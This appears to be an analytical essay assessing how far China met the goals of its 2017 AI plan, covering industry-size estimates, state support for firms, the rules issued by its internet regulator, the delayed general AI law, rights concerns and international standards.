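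The Beijing programme has produced some results. In June 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. This gave Chinese researchers practice with very large models more than a year before ChatGPT. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, also helped found Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. But Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua and might have done well without BAAI. Lehmann's question cannot be scored as a prediction, and the programme had no stated goals to judge its results against.

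Lehmann also reported plans for pilot zones where cities would try out AI technology and policy. Beijing and Shanghai had opened the first two, and the government wanted another 18 by 2023. The science ministry had approved 18 in total by the end of 2021, close to the planned 20, but the number of zones is a poor measure of what they achieved. Local governments also often set ambitious targets. Ding noted that Sichuan's target for the size of its core AI industry was twice Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies.

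### Do government contracts make companies more innovative?

The best evidence that state support works comes from facial recognition. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman linked about 8,000 Chinese facial-recognition companies to a database of about 3 million government contracts. They used each company's software registrations to separate programs for governments from commercial ones. Yang and Yuchtman explained the results at an event recorded in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*.

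The economists compared each company's output before and after its first government contract. Companies showed no unusual rise in new software before winning the contract. From the second quarter afterwards, they produced more government software, as expected, but also more commercial software, and they began to export. Yang and Yuchtman think data explains much of this. A company that analyses police video can use the footage to improve its algorithms, and an algorithm that picks out protesters can also be used to identify customers in a shop.

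Because there was no earlier rise, it is less likely that the government simply chose companies that were already speeding up. Companies may still have bid for a contract just when they had a promising product, and contracts also bring money and reputation. The exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which fits Larsen's worry about advanced markets.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, dispute the claim about data. They examined procurement contracts, company constitutions and regulations, and found that the rules tightly limit what a company may do with government data. Many companies use public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. They also found that the state usually holds only a minority stake in AI companies and leaves daily business to the founders. Their documents show what the rules permit, while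 the economists measured what companies produced, so the two studies conflict less than it seems. Neither study is much evidence about language models, which learn mostly from text that doesn't come from the police.

The effect of the 2017 plan as a whole is even harder to isolate. Sheehan describes such plans as "call-and-response", in which the leadership names a priority and officials, investors and even parents choosing a child's degree respond. After 2017, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software. Sheehan, who talked to entrepreneurs and investors at the time, believes the plan had a real effect on start-ups and research, but admits that nobody can fully separate that effect from the existing momentum.

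### How big is the core AI industry?

The plan's goal for 2020 was a core industry of more than 150 billion yuan. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) cited a vice minister of industry who put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, so it would have had to almost triple in a year to meet the goal. In January 2021, Xinhua reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, put the AI industry at 303 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1%. That implies about 263 billion yuan in 2019, five times the vice minister's figure.

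Other organisations' counts differ just as widely. The lowest in the table is a forecast from the Internet Society of China, reported in Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The highest comes from CCID, another institute under the industry ministry, which counts "core industries for smart economy", according to Ma's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026).

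| Who counted | Year | Billion yuan | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society of China (forecast) | 2020 | 71 | 150 |
| Intel and Deloitte (worked back from 2021) | 2020 | about 158 | 150 |
| CAICT | 2020 | 303 | 150 |
| Shenzhen AI Industry Association | 2020 | 325 | 150 |
| CAICT, leaving out applications | 2025 | about 540 | 400 |
| CAICT, full count | 2025 | more than 1,200 | 400 |
| CCID | 2025 | 4,770 | 400 |

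iiMedia Research's *2025年中国智能硬件市场发展状况与用户行为调查数据* puts China's AI industry at exactly 150 billion yuan in 2020 and forecasts exactly 400 billion for 2025. Both figures match the plan's targets, so the market-research firm may well have copied them.

The government's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2025 comes from CAICT, which gave it as an expectation in December 2025, according to iChongqing's *China’s Core AI Industry To Top 1.2 Trillion Yuan In 2025* (2025). A vice minister repeated it in January and credited unnamed "relevant institutions", according to the transcript in China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026). In March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, presented it as the industry's value, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In August China Daily (2026) still described it as an estimate and reported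 growth of 40% on the year before. The ministry endorses the number, but its announcements all repeat one estimate, so they don't confirm each other.

CAICT counts AI revenue broadly. In its breakdown for 2024, reported by TechNode (2025), applications accounted for 566.5 billion of about 908 billion yuan, with growth driven by AI phones, computers and connected cars. Models and frameworks accounted for only 31.5 billion. Much of the applications revenue arguably falls outside the core industry under the narrower definition that Ding found in some Chinese plans.

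In 2025, applications made up 55% of CAICT's total. The remaining 540 billion yuan or so still exceeds the goal of 400 billion but is only about half of the 2030 goal. Most of it is infrastructure, and some of the money presumably goes to foreign chip suppliers such as Nvidia.

Local figures don't add up to the national ones. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half of the country's total. That implies about 700 billion nationally, which matches the figure from the government's internet statistics centre in People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *China’s AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025) but not CAICT's 900 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reports more than 550 billion yuan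 for 2025, up over 30%. Shanghai's 2024 figure must then have been around 420 billion, which together with Beijing's would exceed the 700 billion for the whole country.

By most counts, China met the 2020 goal for the core industry, though the answer depends on the definition. It met the 2025 goal under all but the narrowest definitions. The plan needed growth of about 22% a year after 2020, and CAICT's figures imply about 32%, assuming the institute didn't widen its definition along the way. Forecasts from 2021 also suggested that China would meet the 2025 goal. The research firm iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) put the industry at nearly 200 billion yuan in 2021, well below CAICT's figure for 2020, but still forecast more than 450 billion by 2025. The worldwide boom that ChatGPT later set off probably added more to the final total than Chinese officials did.

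### Related industries

The plan's goals for related industries, 1 trillion yuan in 2020 and 5 trillion in 2025, are harder to check because there seems to be no official figure for either year that fits the category. In March 2026 the head of the planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, predicted more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). That is also the plan's target for 2030, and Zheng did not say how much of it China had already reached.

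Nobody can say whether China met the 2025 goal for related industries. CCID's figure of 4.77 trillion yuan would fall just short, but CCID says it covers only the core industry. The industry ministry's figure of 38.3 trillion yuan would easily exceed the goal, but it covers all digital industries, which is far too broad.

The 2030 goals may be no easier to check, because officials have begun to use a new category. In July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set the city a target of 250 billion yuan for the "core industries of the intelligent economy". CCID expects that category to reach 12.6 trillion yuan nationally by 2030, more than twelve times the national plan's goal for the core AI industry.

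### Did AI become the "main driving force"?

The 2017 plan called for AI to be the main driving force of industrial upgrading and economic transformation by 2025, but it was not. Even CAICT's broad count of the core industry was equal to less than 1% of China's GDP that year, which was 140.19 trillion yuan according to the planning agency, NDRC (2026). The true share is smaller because CAICT adds up revenue, which, unlike GDP, can count the same component several times.

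A small AI industry can still transform an economy if the rest of the economy uses its products. Li Lecheng reported that by the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI. Most had not, and a company might count as an adopter if it used a single camera to check for defects. The ministry's 15 showcase factories, which are exceptions, use AI in over 70% of their operations and have raised efficiency by 29% on average. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) described AI's integration with the economy as still moving from shallow to deep.

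The AI Plus directive of August 2025 suggests that the State Council saw much work left to do. Four months before the 2025 deadline, it called for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set a target "penetration rate" for AI devices, agents and applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Sheehan thinks such targets are often too vague to measure and matter mainly as a signal to officials.

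That signal may be weaker than in 2017. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and many local governments were struggling to pay their bills. But the richer cities, where most AI companies are, have more to spend, and they could work out what pays before others copy them. Sheehan also sees an obstacle that money won't remove. A restaurant could join a delivery app in an afternoon, but a factory has to rebuild its processes around AI. Schneider's investors had the same complaint about custom projects in 2019.

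## Did China write the AI rules that the plan promised?

China wrote AI rules faster than one DigiChina contributor had feared. Since 2022, its regulators have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, AI labels and AI companions. China had already met the 2017 plan's modest goal for rules by 2020, and it met most of the goal for 2025. But it still has no general AI law, and its officials have more practice checking models for banned political content than for dangerous abilities.

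### Why Lucero feared paralysis

Karman Lucero argued in an essay for DigiChina that the Communist Party's tightening control could leave China unable to regulate AI well. The argument has five steps:

1. The 2017 plan was a signal to Chinese institutions that the Party would rule AI, as much as a signal to the world that China would lead in it.
2. Officials had reportedly reacted to tighter ideological control with fear. When they couldn't tell what their leaders wanted, doing nothing seemed safer than trying something new.
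3. Chinese agencies, at least fifteen of which helped draft the plan, have a history of infighting. Putting a committee in charge doesn't make them cooperate.
4. In other countries, civil society groups have made up for slow legislatures, but Xi Jinping had overseen a crackdown on such groups in China. Chinese courts had been inventive mainly in shielding themselves from criticism.
5. Regulation could therefore stall. China had no national law on the safety of self-driving cars, while 40 American states had passed laws or issued executive orders on them.

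Lucero hedged almost all of these claims, writing that nobody could say for certain why China had so few AI laws and offering paralysis only as a possible reason. Lucero also saw signs that the Party had noticed the problem, but wrote that the success of its remedies "remains an open question".

A longer law review article, Lucero's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (2019), sets out the theory behind the essay. AI has no clear legal definition, so a law on "AI" could cover everything or nothing. This vagueness at first helps the central government claim authority over whatever AI turns out to be. Over time, though, agencies may become worse at sharing information and dividing up tasks, which Lucero called "institutional decay". Lucero asked whether a law requiring AI to be "ethical" would mean any more than one requiring people to be "good", and recommended regulating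 particular uses of AI instead.

Thomas Lehmann was more hopeful in an essay for DigiChina. In May 2019 the ethics centre at the BAAI research institute released the Beijing AI Principles on how to develop, use and govern AI. They were among the first guidelines on privacy, freedom and rights from a Chinese organisation with government backing. Lehmann thought they could guide later regulation, because BAAI worked with officials and companies and could help turn vague principles into practice.

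### What the regulators did

The table combines the history in Singer and Sheehan with *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. It lists the date each rule took effect, except for the ethics measures, where it lists the date regulators issued them.

| Date | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm; give users control over personalisation; promote "positive energy" |
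| January 2023 | Synthetic media, including deepfakes | Label AI-generated content; register users under their real names |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Keep banned content out of a model's answers |
| September 2025 | Labelling | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Support AI research; strengthen ethical standards and safety regulation |
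| March 2026 | Ethics review | Set up an ethics committee for AI work that may pose ethical risks |
| July 2026 | Human-like AI companions | Assess safety and report to the regulator |

Only the Cybersecurity Law comes from the national legislature. Its passages on AI mostly set tasks for the state, according to Yicai Global's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*, which described the amendment when it was still a draft. Companies' detailed duties come from departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue themselves.

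Several of these rules can apply to a single service. Before a company launches an AI companion, a chatbot that imitates a human personality, it must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial branch of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It must do this again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The ethics measures may also apply, and Latham & Watkins note that they require an expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's emotions. The company must also follow the older rules on labels and banned content.

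Some of the rules have changed products. After 2022, for example, platforms added a switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations. Other rules, such as the duty to spread "positive energy", are too vague to enforce. Lucero had complained about similarly vague language in the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which required network operators to "respect social morality".

Still, regulators did much of what Lucero's article recommended, writing rules for one use of AI at a time. They also showed some of the flexibility that Lucero thought was disappearing. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate, which is practically impossible. Scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and by July the CAC had softened the text.

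Lucero's warning that AI regulation might stall is *not borne out*. Lehmann's hope for the Beijing AI Principles *cannot be scored*, because Lehmann wrote only of their potential, and their influence is hard to trace. Almost every set of AI principles mentions privacy and rights, so finding them in a later rule is weak evidence that the Beijing principles shaped it. The early CAC rules, at least, owed more to the Party's wish to control information than to any ethical code.

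### Why the rules came quickly and the AI law didn't

The Party's desire for control gave the internet regulator, the CAC, a reason to act, although Lucero had expected it to paralyse officials. By 2020 algorithms were choosing what news and entertainment hundreds of millions of people saw, and personalised feeds could keep users from seeing official stories. The CAC already policed online content and reported directly to the Party's Central Committee. That reporting line, which Lucero had listed as a sign of centralisation, probably also helped the CAC prevail over rival agencies.

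The CAC could also issue departmental rules without going through the legislature, where a draft law typically needs three reviews, according to Business Standard. The register of algorithms from the 2022 rules then became the model for registering generative AI services, and CAC staff learned what information to ask companies for.

A general AI law has to settle questions that concern many ministries. The State Council planned to submit a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). By May 2025 the bill had still not moved up the list of priorities, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). Singer and Sheehan link the delay to a shift after ChatGPT appeared, when the leadership put growth ahead of control because Chinese companies were behind and the economy was weak. The economic planning agency, the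 NDRC, gained influence over AI policy and signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second of seven agencies, after the CAC.

Chinese legal scholars describe the delay as a strategy. In an interview in 中国网's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that uses of AI differ so much that a general law might contain only empty principles. He said China therefore began with small, quick rules and would write a general law once it had enough experience. This is close to Lucero's argument against regulating "AI" as such. But Zhi's account makes the delay look more deliberate than it was, since the State Council had meant to have a draft ready in 2024.

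The State Council's plan for 2026, published in May, called for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature listed the bill only among projects to research and draft, with a review if circumstances allowed. In July the NDRC's spokesperson also promised to speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng made the latest promise on 3 November 2026, announcing faster work on "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation. China still had no unified national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. 凤凰AI研究院's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that companies will get transition periods and "sandboxes" where they can test products under lighter rules. In return, developers and operators are to disclose safety risks, incidents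 and vulnerabilities.

### Cities, courts and civil society

Lucero made several narrower points, and they have had mixed results.

Lucero thought that local governments' tradition of experimenting was in decline, but this is *not borne out*, at least in two rich cities, Shenzhen and Shanghai. In 2022 both passed regulations to promote their AI industries, years before any national AI law. Shenzhen also adopted rules for self-driving cars that year, including on who is liable after an accident. However, local rules are invalid if they contradict national ones, and local governments mostly adapt national policy, according to *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished 2026 draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues.

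The gap in national law lasted much longer for self-driving cars. In August 2026, more than six years after the essay, lawmakers began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). This fits Lucero's picture of slow institutions well. A traffic law involves police, carmakers, insurers and several ministries, and no single agency could fill the gap as the CAC did for online content.

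Lucero thought the Supreme People's Court might issue guidance on cases involving algorithms. In 2021 it did so for one technology, telling lower courts how to handle civil disputes over facial recognition. Under that guidance, shops and hotels that scan faces without a legal basis can be liable. Lucero raised only a possibility, which can't be judged right or wrong, but the court was more willing to take on a new technology than the essay might suggest.

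Lucero correctly expected that independent civil society groups would have little say. The people who softened the generative AI rules were scholars and companies, whom the government had reason to listen to. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) found the same pattern in China's foreign policy on AI, which stresses sovereignty and cooperation between states and gives little attention to nongovernmental groups.

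### Whom do the rules protect?

A defender of Lucero could reply that a country with many rules can still have weak institutions or give its people little protection. Lucero had, after all, advised readers to watch how institutions developed instead of trusting stated principles.

The reply is only partly right about institutions. The CAC now has a working register, experienced staff and a growing caseload, with 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, so it is hard to argue that it has decayed. But the CAC is one strong agency with a particular interest in information, and its success is little evidence about AI regulation in transport or medicine.

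The reply is stronger on rights. The generative AI rules require companies and users to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, among other things, incites subversion or damages the national image. Yaqiu Wang writes that in practice developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the answers. In tests, leading Chinese models have refused or evaded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, or repeated the official line. Chinese users have some protection against companies but much less against the state. The 2021 privacy law, for example, restricts companies' automated decisions and unfair differences in how they treat customers.

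In an interview with Costigan, Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch worried that Xinjiang, where the authorities track Uyghurs through biometrics and real-time monitoring, was a new model of social control that could spread to the rest of China and abroad. Police elsewhere in China already had a less intrusive system for tracking people and predicting dissent. Yaqiu Wang cites a 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. This finding partly supports Maya Wang's fear, since it shows surveillance of minorities reaching beyond China's borders, but it doesn't show the Xinjiang model spreading to the majority.

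People with disabilities are another group that AI policy could have served better. Siodhbhra Parkin's essay for DigiChina noted that the 2017 plan covers smart healthcare and care for the elderly but does not mention using technology to support disabled people. China had 85 million disabled people by the official count and perhaps 200 million by a broader definition. Parkin thought officials treated disability as a medical problem to reduce rather than a matter of rights, and rarely consulted disabled people's own organisations. Companies could make a similar mistake, as when the online retailer JD.com advertised AI jobs for disabled people that consisted of tagging data, with little pay and few prospects.

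In 2023 China passed an accessibility law. It requires websites and apps built with public money to gradually meet accessibility standards, but only encourages commercial ones to do so. It also requires officials to seek the views of disabled people's representatives when writing accessibility rules. This is partly what Parkin wanted, though officials can consult people without acting on their views. Parkin hoped that AI could do much more for disabled people if officials and companies listened to them. That *cannot be scored*, because it depends on how well they listen.

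### Weapons and global standards

Costigan's other two interviews were about international rules. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, pointed to a loophole in China's position on lethal autonomous weapons. China supported a treaty banning their use but not their research and development, and defined them so narrowly that no weapon would qualify. Scharre left open whether the offer was sincere, so he made no prediction to check against later events. China has since avoided broader commitments. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint for the ethical military use of AI that dozens of countries backed in Seoul. In early 2026 China and the United States did not join a similar declaration in Spain.

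Danit Gal, who was working on a technical standard herself, said that global bodies had not yet managed to create international AI policy, and that standards could help but would take time. China has since led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the market regulator's figures in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general matters such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities. The figures don't show how many companies outside China follow the standards.

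China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China saw the organisation as a rival to Western-led bodies and wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in it. Gal's expectation of slow progress is *borne out*. Seven years later, countries have plenty of technical standards but are still setting up competing bodies to agree on policy.

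### Did China meet the goals for rules?

China met the 2020 goal, which was only to set initial norms and rules in some areas. The Beijing AI Principles were one set of norms, and an expert committee under the science ministry published national principles a month after those came out. From January 2020 the CAC also required labels on deepfake audio and video. Many uses of AI were still unregulated, as Lucero complained that same month.

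The 2025 goal has two parts: initial laws, norms and policies, and "AI security assessment and control capabilities". China met the first part. By the end of 2025 it had laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, along with departmental rules for the main consumer uses of AI. Chambers and Partners' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* also concluded that the foundations had largely taken shape. A general AI law would have strengthened the case, but the plan didn't specifically ask for one.

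China only partly met the second part. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and China has done more about security. Regulators can assess whether a chatbot gives approved answers and keep it off the market if it doesn't. They have done much less about the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control. Around the time DeepSeek released R1, sixteen Chinese companies announced voluntary safety commitments, and a few weeks later a new association presented itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But in July 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group still described China's requirements for foundation models, the general models behind chatbots and other products, as modest.

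That may soon change. In a speech the same month, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Such measures would provide the assessment and control capabilities that the plan had scheduled for 2025.
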